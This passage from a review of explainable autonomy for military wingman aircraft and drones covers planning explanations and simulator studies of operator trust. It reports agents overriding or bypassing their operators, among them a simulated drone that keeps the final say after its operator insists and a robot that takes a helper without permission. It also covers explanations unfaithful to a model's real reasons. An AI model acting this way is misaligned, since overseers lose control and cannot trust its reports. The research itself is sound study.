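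The pilot would also respond differently to a detour than to a change of goal. If a wingman is taking a long route to its original target, she may only need to correct one fact, such as the position of a missile battery. If it has changed its goal, she has to decide whether she agrees with the new one and find someone to finish the old task.

Dannenhauer and colleagues predict that operators who know an agent can change its goals will suspect a change whenever it does something odd. If they are right, it is worth telling the pilot that the wingman's goal has not changed, even when the wingman has only moved to avoid bad weather. They offered examples and open questions, but did not build a system or test one on people.

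### From a trace to an answer

To answer such questions, the software has to keep a trace, a record of what it observed and decided at each step. Here is an invented trace for the wingman that leaves its valley.

| Time | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Discrepancy: Wingman Two's radar expected on, observed silent for 40 seconds | What happened? |
| 14:02:11 | Goal change: from searching the valley to protecting Wingman Two | Were you pursuing another goal? |
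| 14:02:12 | Plan choice: close escort. Rejected: escort from a distance while still searching | Why this path? |

When the pilot asks a question, the software looks for the point where the wingman's decision began to differ from what she expected. If she asks why the wingman stopped searching, she expected it to keep its old goal, so the two differ from 14:02:11. The answer should give the new goal and the silent radar that prompted it. If she asks why the wingman is flying so close to Wingman Two, she has already accepted the escort, so the two differ from 14:02:12. The answer should then compare the two plans.

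Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that the agent answer in layers. It might first report that it dropped a goal because of a discrepancy it could not resolve. If the operator asks why it could not resolve it, the agent would go back through the trace and name the action that had become impossible and the part of the goal that depended on it. A busy pilot could stop after the first answer.

The trace can get large because an agent may take thousands of actions and change goals several times between contacts with its operator. Dannenhauer and colleagues leave open how many rejected plans the agent should store. It could save memory by recomputing those plans when someone asks, but that takes time and works only if it has kept the data it had when it made the decision. The Tactical Battle Manager overwrites its old forecasts, so it would have difficulty answering a question like the one about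 the fire.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) specifies that an explanation should include the information the drone had when it made the decision, the decision itself, and a rationale that a person can understand. The paper concerns drones that search rivers for people in trouble, and firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, helped develop the scenarios.

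Suppose a drone finds someone in the water and has to decide whether to call for a second drone with a flotation device. It estimates that the rescue boat will take six minutes and the device three (both times are invented), so it calls for the device. If the boat's crew can see the six-minute estimate, they can correct it, perhaps because they are only two minutes away. If they see only the decision and the rationale, "requesting a flotation device because it will arrive first", they might not notice the mistake. Likewise, a wingman should report both that it is going to help Wingman Two and that Wingman Two's radar has been silent for 40 seconds, because the pilot may know that Wingman Two switched the radar off on purpose.

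In the design by Agrawal and colleagues, the software generates the rationale when it makes the decision, so the rationale is less likely to be a plausible story made up afterwards. They also ask designers to consider when a human might overrule a decision because of its explanation. This is a good test of what to put on a cockpit display, because information that could never change the pilot's response probably wastes her time. The three parts leave out the projected outcome, level 3 of the SAT model, so a wingman would have to add an estimate of how long it will be away. Agrawal and colleagues had modelled these exchanges on paper but not yet tried them on real aircraft.

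### Why this and not that

People who ask "why did you do that?" usually have an alternative in mind, and a contrastive explanation compares the decision with that alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* treats the question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the pilot asks why the wingman did not escort from a distance, the planner solves the problem again with distant escort required, and she can compare the new plan with the original.

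In the earlier example, the comparison would have shown the pilot that a distant escort protected the teammate just as well and covered twice as much of the valley. She would probably have overruled the decision to escort closely.

The comparison depends on the agent's information. If the wingman has the wrong location for a missile battery, it will misjudge the pilot's alternative in the same way as its own plan. Dannenhauer and colleagues also note that software generally cannot prove that no better plan exists, and suggest letting the human propose alternatives until satisfied, either during the mission or afterwards. Doing this afterwards seems more realistic for a pilot in combat.

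### Model reconciliation

A supervisor may find a plan strange because she and the agent are working from different information. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way to fix this. The human and the agent each have a model of the current situation, the goals, and what each action requires and does. The agent explains its plan by correcting the human's model, and it should make the fewest corrections needed for its plan to look like the best one available.

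Let M_H be the human's model, π the agent's plan, and E a set of corrections. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. An explanation is complete if

C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E),

and the minimal explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections. A later textbook, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), still defines explanation as a change to the human's model that makes the agent's best plan look best there too. The corrections have to agree with the agent's own model. Without that rule, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, the agent could generate explanations that it knows to be false.

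One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. To explain the step, it is enough to tell the person that driving requires a tucked arm.

That explanation can stop working if the person learns more. She doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If she finds out that driving requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate step to lower it, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it, stays valid whatever else she learns. The short version might suit a pilot with half a minute to decide, and the long one a debriefing before she flies with the same type of wingman again.

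Chakraborti and colleagues tested how much shorter a minimal explanation is than a full one by deleting parts of the human's model in standard planning problems. In problems about stacking blocks and driving a planetary rover, one to three corrections out of a possible ten were enough. In logistics problems, the minimal explanation had to cover at least four of the five differences. On the blocks problems, finding the minimal explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they had ten. Those times come from a 2017 workstation, but search time grows exponentially with the number of differences, so faster computers would give only limited help. A faster approximate method did not guarantee that the plan would look best to the human.

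The method also does not explain why a goal changed, which is what a wingman most needs it to explain. The goal is part of the model, and the escort is the best plan given that goal, so "its goal is now to protect Wingman Two" could be a complete explanation for leaving the valley. The pilot would still not know why the goal had changed or whether the change was justified, so the software would have to go back to the discrepancy in its trace.

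Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the agent already has the human's model and that the human can plan as well as the agent can. A wingman could estimate what its pilot knows from what her display has shown, but she may not have looked at it.

### Doing what the supervisor expects

A wingman could avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan its supervisor already expects, even if another plan is better. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches in a planner that minimises

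number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan.

The designer sets α, the number of corrections worth making to save one unit of cost.

In a hypothetical example, the wingman can fly north or south of a ridge. The pilot's map shows a missile battery to the north, so she expects the wingman to take the southern route, which takes ten minutes. The wingman has detected that the battery has gone, and the northern route would take seven minutes. It can fly south without explaining anything, or fly north and tell her the battery has gone.

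| Plan | Corrections | Extra minutes | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, as expected | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| North, with an explanation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On a routine flight, three minutes may hardly matter, and an α of 0.1 favours the route the pilot expects. If a teammate is in danger, an α of 1 favours going north and explaining. The two plans score equally when α is one third.

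Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off with a robot that had to take a photograph in a damaged building, where rubble blocked the route its commander expected. The robot could stay close to that route by clearing a passage, a high-cost action, and making one correction to the commander's map. The best route required no clearing but needed three corrections. In a set of similar map problems, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that fully matched the human's expectations cost 16, nearly three times as much as the best plans, though the ratio depends on the maps.

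Predictable behaviour also has hidden drawbacks. If the wingman flies south without telling the pilot anything, she will go on believing in a missile battery that has gone, and may waste time avoiding it. If she expects the wingman to keep searching the valley, behaving predictably means leaving its teammate without help. A designer can make the way a wingman helps more predictable, for instance by having it always join from the same side, but the decision to help will sometimes still need explaining.

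### When people use these explanations

Mathematics can show that a plan is best in a corrected model, but not that a person has understood the corrections or can work out what follows from them. In a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could do this, using maps of a damaged building.

In an initial study, 22 people explained a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of those who could write as much as they liked marked every difference between the maps. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimal explanations, so the formal idea resembles something people do. But participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes.

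Another 27 people then judged whether a robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were right in the great majority of cases, and most participants said they trusted the robot more.

However, participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map and so, by the formal definition, needed no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to a scoring scheme that rewarded caution and to the effort of finding the best route by eye. A pilot has even less time to check a route, so she may want reassurance about plans that need no explanation under that definition.

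The study is weak evidence about trust because the robot never proposed an impossible route, although participants had been told they would lose 400 points for accepting one.

The mathematics also treats explanations with the same number of corrections as equally good, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, describes evidence that users prefer some formally equivalent explanations to others. For example, "the northern battery has moved" and "the southern route is closed" each count as one correction, but only the first might matter to a pilot about to fly north.

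### Volunteered and requested explanations

An explanation given on request takes none of the pilot's time until she wants it, and it can address exactly what puzzles her. But she first has to notice that the aircraft did something unexpected and know what to ask. An explanation given without a request can alert her when she is looking elsewhere, but it interrupts her, and the software has to predict what will surprise her. In the water case, the drone could not have volunteered anything useful, because it had no record that its operator expected a direct flight.

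Agrawal and colleagues' drones explain themselves when asked. The simulated drone in *The Ideal Rebellion*, by Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, gives its reasons unprompted before it departs from an order. Its operator tells it where to drop herbicide on invasive plants. If the drone detects endangered plants near the target, it reports that it objects and why, and suggests other targets if it can find any. The operator can pick one of those or insist on the original order, but the drone makes the final decision. It stores the order, its reason for objecting and the alternatives, which would be useful for answering later questions.

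No person took part in the tests. The software used weighted random choice to decide the operator's replies and whether the drone gave way. The work shows that an agent can object, give its reasons and offer alternatives before acting, but not whether an operator would understand the reasons or choose better because of them.

Dannenhauer and colleagues see risks in letting operators ask questions during a flight and in making them wait until it ends. Operators who can ask during the flight may query every small deviation, including ones that don't affect the mission. If they have to wait, they may face tens or hundreds of questions and decide to stop using the drone instead.

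A reasonable compromise would be for the wingman to send a short message whenever its goal changes and explain the details of its route only when the pilot asks. A change of goal usually leaves some other task undone, so the pilot is more likely to need to act. Aha and Coman (2017) argue in *The AI Rebellion* that when an agent resists an order, it is usually because the agent and the human have different information. The message should therefore probably start with what the wingman has detected that the pilot may not know.

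### Language models and the real reason

Language models could make this easier to read by turning a trace into ordinary sentences and answering follow-up questions. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) goes further, proposing that a language model should eventually fly the drone and output "interpretations" along with its actions, so that a human pilot can step in when necessary. Most current work has other aims. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) found that planning for a single drone was the most common use, at 39%, while summaries and reports made up 26%. None of its nine categories is specifically about explaining a drone's decisions.

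A model may produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. The paper studies self-driving cars whose software writes out its reasoning before choosing a path. If the software gives a fallen tree as the reason for changing lanes, and that reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the picture.

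Researchers compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes to see whether better driving came with better reasoning. One version had received extra training to make its paths more accurate. Its paths often improved even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the reasoning was only loosely connected to the driving.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check each link from the scene to the description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. Training with its scores improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over a method that already rewarded agreement between words and actions, and by 18% over one that rewarded only accurate paths. In artificial scenes with rare hazards, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading alternative.

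Passing these checks still does not prove that the stated reason caused the action. A model could write a consistent account and compute its path some other way. A direct test is to overwrite the reasoning, for example by changing "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the car turns. Foutter and colleagues consider this test generally impractical to use in training, but testers could run it on a sample of decisions. Their evidence comes from road driving, so a wingman that explained itself this way would need its own tests.

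*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which works even if nobody can inspect the agent's software. It trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, takes the branch that leads to a particular action, and has a language model put that branch into words. People who read the explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately, but had trouble spotting invented facts in them.

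The method was weak at identifying goals. One test agent explored a whole building before clearing any rubble. When it was pursuing a long-term goal, the explanations identified its general strategy in 90% of cases but its specific goal in only 25%. There were only 20 cases, and for an agent that cleared rubble as it went, the explanations identified the goal 75% of the time. Still, an explanation that gets the strategy right and the goal wrong could badly mislead a pilot who wants to know where her wingman is going. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the tree does not explicitly model causes. It can match the agent's behaviour for reasons that differ from the agent's.

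It is safer to have a language model report numbers that the aircraft's software has already produced. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025) does this for a drone that switches between radio masts. The model receives scores for how much each input, such as signal strength, contributed to the decision, and writes a sentence about them. Because the model might still invent something, the design adds fixed templates, confidence scores and checks by the operator.

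A wingman that follows explicit rules has an advantage here, because its trace can record the discrepancy that triggered the change of goal. Software could report that entry using a template, without a language model. For a wingman that runs on a neural network, engineers could replay the logged decision with Wingman Two's radar working normally. If the aircraft still left the valley in the replay, the silent radar was not necessary for the departure, though it might have been one of two reasons, each sufficient on its own.

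## Simulator experiments with an autonomous teammate in the air

A wingman's software can record why the aircraft changed its goal, but only experiments with people can show whether hearing the reason helps the supervising pilot. In the most direct test, pilots would fly a simulator alongside a wingman that sometimes leaves its route to help a teammate. Only some of the pilots would hear its reasons. A few of the departures would be faults, and the experimenter would freeze the simulation to ask the pilots what was happening.

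A human partner may need to know that a machine intends to help, as well as where it is going. Panganiban, Matthews and Long put this central idea in the title of their 2020 paper, *Transparency in Autonomous Teammates: Intention to Support as Teaming Information*. Other researchers have tested parts of this situation, using a robot that explained why it had left its path, an automated pilot that refused requests, and drones that switched to working for someone else.

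### A robot that explains why it left its path

In *The Journey or the Destination* (2024), Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues paired 82 people with a robot for a virtual military mission. Participants learned the robot's planned path beforehand, but the robot left it during the mission. Some participants received regular updates on what the robot was doing and why, and the rest got no explanation. The new path turned out either better or worse than the original, which made four groups of about 20 people.

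Trust fell after an unexplained departure but stayed about the same after an explained one. People who received explanations also trusted the robot more overall and did not report a heavier workload. Explanations might add more to a pilot's workload, since she is also flying.

Stable trust is useful only if the robot deserves it. The outcome affected trust similarly whether or not the robot explained itself, so when the new path turned out worse, people who had heard the reasons probably still trusted the robot more than people who hadn't. That may be reasonable, because a sound decision can turn out badly. Kox and colleagues describe outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. But the explanations may also have made people too forgiving. In an earlier study that Kox and colleagues cite, participants preferred an expressive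 robot that made errors to a more efficient one. We can't tell from trust ratings alone which of these happened.

The updates covered both what the robot was doing and why, so it is also unclear which part protected trust. Kox and colleagues mention a separate comparison of several kinds of explanation, in which those that gave the cause of an event limited the loss of trust most. In a study of automated driving, explanations strengthened trust when they came before the event instead of after it. Together, these results support having a wingman give its reason just before it turns.

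The robot took a detour but kept the goal its human partner had given it. It did not leave its task to help anyone, so participants never had to decide whether they agreed with a new goal.

### An automated pilot that refuses without giving a reason

An aircraft can also puzzle its supervisor by staying on its route when she wants it to go elsewhere. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied this at Georgia Tech with 27 people, 22 of whom had no flying experience. Each participant sat in the mock cabin of a small military aircraft while an automated pilot flew it off the simulated coast of San Diego. They had to find and classify ships on a screen. Rings around enemy ships marked the range of their weapons, and the aircraft took damage whenever it entered one.

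The participants were riding in the aircraft they supervised, so they could see it turn through the simulated windows. A wingman's supervisor may have only a symbol on a map. The automated pilot behaved in four ways:

| Behaviour | What happened when the participant clicked on a new point |
|---|---|
| Waypoint | The aircraft left its search pattern and headed for the point |
| Collaborative | The aircraft went there if it could; otherwise it displayed an alert and kept to its pattern |
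| Collision avoidance | The aircraft went there but steered around enemy ships, and the screen showed its planned path |
| Search optimisation | The aircraft headed for the point; it also suggested new search patterns on request, for the participant to accept or reject |

Everyone flew each behaviour twice, once with 10 ships moving at 5 knots and once with 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern. That gave 216 missions.

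The collaborative behaviour frustrated participants the most. In interviews afterwards, they said this was mainly because they could not see the logic behind the automated pilot's decisions. The alert showed them that the aircraft would not go where they wanted (level 1 of the SAT model), but not why (level 2).

However, no version of the automated pilot explained its refusals, so participants may have disliked the refusals themselves as much as the lack of a reason. The other measures also fit poorly with Agbeyibor and colleagues' conclusion that sharing authority without transparency raises workload and lowers both situation awareness and people's opinion of their own performance. On average, participants rated their own performance highest under the collaborative behaviour. In the missions with 10 ships, they also answered more awareness questions correctly under it than under any other.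 Mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between the four behaviours.

The evidence shows that unexplained refusals annoy people, but not that they reduce situation awareness. They might improve it if operators go back to the map to look for the cause. Participants clicked on more new points under the collaborative behaviour, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.051) and some of the extra clicks may have been repeated requests.

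### An aircraft that steers around threats

Under the collision-avoidance behaviour, the aircraft departed from its path whenever an enemy ship was in the way. It did so using a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the aircraft may approach a danger. For each enemy ship the software calculates

h = d² − R²,

where d is the distance to the ship and R is the radius of its ring. The value of h is positive outside the ring and zero at its edge. The software starts from û, the steering command that would take the aircraft straight to its next point, and looks for the closest command u that is safe:

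minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every enemy ship.

The designer chooses the function α, which must be zero when h is zero. The aircraft may therefore approach a ring, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer and must not cross the ring.

Suppose a stationary ship has a ring with a radius of 3 kilometres, and the designer sets α(h) = 2h, with time in minutes. The aircraft may then approach the ship at no more than d − 9/d kilometres per minute. That limit is 3.2 at a distance of 5 kilometres, 1.75 at 4 kilometres and zero at the edge of the ring. An aircraft flying straight at the ship at 4 kilometres per minute would have to start turning about 5.6 kilometres away. Someone watching the map would see it leave its path more than 2.5 kilometres outside the ring.

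This method makes the turn easy to explain, because the software can identify which ship's limit forced it. The experiment's screen showed the planned path as a trail of green markers. It could also have shown a short message identifying the ship the aircraft was avoiding.

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compares this behaviour with the waypoint behaviour in more detail. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment. The cabin, payment and session length match, and one statistical test in the second paper has the degrees of freedom expected from 216 missions. Their results should therefore count as one body of evidence, even though the second paper reports 28 participants.

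With 10 ships, the aircraft took hardly any damage under either behaviour. With 20, damage rose under the waypoint behaviour but mostly stayed low under collision avoidance. The missions with collision avoidance took longer. To combine damage and time, Agbeyibor and colleagues gave each mission the score

[2 − (D/D_max + T/T_max)] / 2,

where D is the damage, T is the time, and the maximums are the highest values any participant recorded. Higher scores are better.

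Collision avoidance scored higher, but the result depends on giving damage and time equal weight. Suppose one mission has 10% of the maximum damage and takes 80% of the maximum time, while another has 50% of each. The first scores 0.55 and the second 0.50. If time counted twice as much as damage, the first would drop to 0.43 and the second would stay at 0.50. A pilot whose teammate is in danger might well care more about time.

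Sometimes the software could not find a safe command, for example because rings overlapped or ships closed in on the aircraft. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into a ring unless the participant rerouted it. In the missions with 20 ships, such failures caused high damage scores for at least five participants, nearly a fifth of the total. Five more results were so extreme that the published chart omits them.

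Agbeyibor and colleagues also argue that collision avoidance made results more predictable. They base this on the middle half of the scores, which spanned 0.057 with collision avoidance and 0.163 with the waypoint behaviour. But that measure leaves out the extreme scores, where the failures occurred.

Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the participants' failure to step in as overreliance. They also mention a simpler possible cause, that participants had 20 ships to classify and may have had no attention left for monitoring the aircraft. A program of this kind can normally detect when its calculation has no solution, so a warning would probably have been simple to add. The warning would have shown participants exactly when to stop relying on the automation.

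People who had experienced a failure trusted the aircraft less afterwards. Most participants said that in real life they would let it handle general navigation but not precise flying close to enemy ships. This distinction was sensible, but some participants learned it only after taking damage.

### What the participants knew about their aircraft

The Georgia Tech researchers tested awareness with one question after each mission. With 10 ships, participants did about equally well under the waypoint and collision-avoidance behaviours. With 20 ships, 19 of 27 participants (70.3%) answered correctly under the waypoint behaviour, compared with 12 of 27 (44.4%) under collision avoidance.

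Participants spent as much time looking at the control screen under both behaviours, so the eye-tracking data don't support the explanation that they stopped watching once the aircraft was operating autonomously. They may have looked without taking in as much.

The questions may also have differed in difficulty. The example question for the waypoint missions with 20 ships was how many red targets appeared, while the example for collision avoidance was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Neither was about the aircraft's plans or reasons. So the result is weak evidence that automation reduced awareness of the ships, and it does not show whether participants understood why their aircraft turned.

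The interviews are more informative on that point. Participants complained most about a lack of transparency, and several objected that the aircraft did not turn at once towards a point they had clicked on. An aircraft needs room to turn, but the screen showed its route as straight lines. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the curved path it would actually fly. For this sort of surprise, an accurate forecast of the movement would work better than a reason, because the operator would not need to ask for an explanation.

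Two participants interpreted the aircraft's movements as steps towards its own goals or as suggestions to the operator, although the designers had built in neither. A pilot supervising an autonomous wingman could make the same mistake if it turned towards a damaged aircraft for an unrelated reason.

The automated pilot never left its route to help anyone. The researchers also changed the aircraft's behavior and the screen display at the same time, so they could not isolate the effect of the information shown.

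### Drones that leave to work for someone else

*Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) describes a simulator experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich in which drones left to support other people. The participants were 10 military helicopter pilots with an average of almost 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot had three drones to scout for a transport mission. Ground units such as convoys could ask to borrow one, and the pilot had to fit the request into the existing plan.

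The pilots worked in three ways. They planned everything themselves, chose from a list of workable plans that the software generated, or received the plan the software rated best, which they could change by picking a different drone or moving the new task to another point in the schedule.

Each pilot flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes. Once in every mission, the simulation froze without warning and the pilot marked on a blank map where the three drones were. The pilot also drew an area around each mark to show where else the drone might be. The table sets the average result for manual planning at 100.

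| Measure | Manual planning | List of plans | One proposed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload | 100 | 112 | 88 |
| Time to deal with a request | 100 | 71 | 66 |
| Error in the drones' positions | 100 | 97 | 125 |
| Size of the area of uncertainty | 100 | 79 | 130 |

With a single proposed plan, pilots responded faster and found the work easier, but they were worse at saying where their drones were. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a plan better when they have worked through the decision themselves. Pilots who had to compare several plans from a list located the drones about as well as those who planned by hand, which fits this idea.

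The pilots also seemed to realise that they had lost track of the wingman, since they drew larger areas of uncertainty and some said so. That is encouraging, because a pilot who knows this can look for the aircraft.

Ten pilots are too few to establish any of this. Roth and Schulte describe the results as trends that are not significant, although they later call the difference in position errors significant. The Georgia Tech experiment offers some support, because with 20 ships its participants answered the most awareness questions correctly under search optimisation, where they had to review the automated pilot's suggestions. But that finding has the same weakness as the other results from single questions.

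These drones left the pilot's mission to help someone else, as a supportive wingman would, but only after the pilot had agreed. A wingman that leaves first and reports afterwards gives its pilot even less chance to work through the decision. If Roth and Schulte are right about memory, the pilot might forget where the wingman had gone even after reading and accepting its explanation.

The experiment varied how much planning the software did, but not the reasons it gave. The map questions also covered only the drones' positions, and knowing these is level 1 of situation awareness. A pilot could have marked a drone correctly without remembering which convoy it was helping or when it would return.

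### A helper called away without permission

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied what happens when an agent skips the request for approval. The task took place on the ground, in a simple two-dimensional simulation. Thirty people, all from Kroon's social network, each worked with two software robots to search 14 buildings and carry injured victims to safety. HelperBot followed the participant and carried out instructions. RescueBot searched independently but had to ask the participant before borrowing HelperBot.

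About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot stopped asking and instead announced that it was going to remove an obstacle or rescue a victim, and ordered HelperBot to assist. For the participant, this was quite like a wingman's departure, because a machine that had been working at their side left to help another member of the team. Kroon made sure that RescueBot was still serving the mission, so that participants would object to the loss of control rather than to RescueBot's goal.

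Kroon then compared two ways of restoring trust. In one group, RescueBot promised to do better. In the other, it made the same kind of promise and also gave up some of its authority. From then on it recommended actions instead of announcing them, and the participant had a button that stopped it from calling HelperBot. Average trust scores changed as follows:

| Group | Before RescueBot acted alone | Just afterwards | At the end |
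|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and change of authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Neither approach restored trust, which on average kept falling in both groups. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of what RescueBot had done. Six of the 15 people who had the button never pressed it.

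The promises may still have helped. Every participant received one, so trust might have fallen further without it. The study also had no group in which RescueBot kept asking permission, and other problems could have lowered trust. The simulation slowed from about a tenth of a second per step at the start to more than a second near the end, and several participants complained about slow robots.

One participant wrote that the robots had acted entirely on the participant's decisions. Kroon takes this as acceptance of what RescueBot did, but the participant may never have noticed that it had acted alone. A trust questionnaire gives the same score in either case. Asking who had sent HelperBot away would have distinguished participants who approved of the departure from those who missed it.

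Another participant was happy to give the robots a good deal of control but would have liked to keep HelperBot, which RescueBot called away just when it was needed. This again shows the drawback of backup behaviour for the person who loses a helper.

Many participants also struggled to follow what the robots were doing. All messages appeared in a single chat window in order of arrival, so participants had to read back through them to find out which rooms the robots had searched. They asked for summaries of the searched areas and progress reports on long tasks. RescueBot's messages stated a purpose, such as looking for victims behind an obstacle, but Kroon did not vary these reasons. More explanations in the same window might have made the robots even harder to follow. A pilot who looks back at her display after a busy minute would probably find one line that always shows the wingman's current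 task more useful than a complete log of its messages.

### Passing on information in time

The timing of a message may matter as much as its content. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* (Grimm, Demit and colleagues, 2018) reports an Arizona State University study of 30 three-member crews that flew a simulated drone from the ground and photographed targets. The navigator supplied the limits on height and speed at each point, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer adjusted the camera. They communicated by text, and the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed that would produce a good picture.

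The pilot was a computer program in 10 crews, an ordinary participant in another 10, and an experimenter trained to send and receive information at the right time in the last 10. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions. The researchers introduced unexpected problems, which they called roadblocks, and measured each crew's situation awareness by its success in overcoming them.

Crews with the trained experimenter overcame the most roadblocks. Those with the program did about as well as those with an ordinary human pilot.

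To find out why, Grimm and colleagues measured how often each crew changed its way of working. They used entropy, which in its standard form is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of time a crew spends in arrangement i. A crew that always communicates in the same pattern has an entropy of 0. One that divides its time equally between four patterns has an entropy of 2. Grimm and colleagues applied the measure separately to the crew's messages, its use of the controls and the movements of the drone.

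Crews with the trained experimenter changed how they communicated, used the controls and flew the drone. Crews with an ordinary human pilot changed how they used the controls and flew the drone, but not how they communicated. Crews with the program changed little in any of these respects. This suggests that the program's main weakness was that it kept to the same routine when the situation called for another.

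Volunteered information may improve a crew's awareness, since sending information at the right time often means sending it before anyone asks. But the trained experimenter also knew the task well, which alone could explain much of the advantage. Entropy measures variety, so it cannot distinguish useful messages from useless ones. Overcoming a roadblock also takes skill as well as awareness, so a crew might understand the problem and still miss the photograph. A better test would have the same pilot send the same facts to every crew, unasked to some and only on request to others.

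Across the three conditions, Grimm and colleagues varied who was flying, but not whether the pilot gave reasons or left its task to help somebody.

### Testing the departure itself

These experiments suggest that reasons can keep trust steady after a departure, and that supervisors may lose track of aircraft whose movements they did not plan. They cannot show whether reasons also give a supervisor a more accurate picture. Kox and colleagues varied the explanation but report only its effects on trust and workload. The Munich and Georgia Tech researchers tested what people knew but did not compare results with and without reasons.

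An experiment that combined the two would need both sound and faulty departures. In a faulty one, for example, the wingman might leave to protect a teammate that had switched off its radar on purpose. Some pilots would receive the wingman's reason and others only its new heading. All of them would answer the same questions, including why the wingman had left and what it had stopped doing, and they could cancel the departure. The most useful measure would be how well they told the two kinds apart:

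P(accept a sound departure) − P(accept a faulty departure).

Suppose that pilots who are not given the wingman's reasons accept 70% of its sound departures and 50% of its faulty ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. If pilots who are given reasons accept 90% and 70%, they trust the wingman more but are no better at judging its decisions, because the difference is still 20 points. If they accept 90% and 30%, the difference is 60 points, and the reasons have clearly helped them tell sound departures from faulty ones.

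Such an experiment would also need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose each person in two separate groups answers one question, and the true rates of correct answers are the 70% and 44% from the Georgia Tech missions. The researchers would need a little over 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, they would need nearly 400 per group.

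Few laboratories can find that many military pilots. They can collect more data from each pilot by asking several questions and having everyone fly every condition, as Roth and Schulte did. But a pilot who has seen five departures will expect the sixth, and real departures are hard to interpret partly because they are unexpected. Students are easier to recruit, but they would need a demanding second task to substitute for flying an aircraft, which a pilot has to do while supervising the wingman.

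## Experiments that added reasons and forecasts to the supervisor's display

Several research groups have varied how much of an agent's reasoning people saw, then tested what those people knew or how well they made decisions. The flight simulator experiments did not make this comparison. Most of the agents in these studies were ground vehicles or planning programs, so the results may not all hold for a wingman.

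### Watching a robot that carries supplies

The Autonomous Squad Member, a US military research project, is a simulated robot that travels with foot soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had three groups of 15 students watch it move through six scenarios, each group with a different display.

The status group saw four icons for the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications, which turned yellow or red as these resources ran down. The zones group also saw coloured areas on the map, where red might mean shelling, radio jamming or rough ground and green meant favourable conditions. Boyce and colleagues counted these zones as the robot's reasoning, level 2 of the SAT model. The forecast group saw all this plus a prediction of the resources the robot would have left at the end, and the opacity of each zone showed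 whether it was certain.

Participants answered each question 18 times. The table gives their average scores but omits a question about how often they had stopped to answer questions.

| Question | Status | Zones | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is the least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
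| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last cross? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

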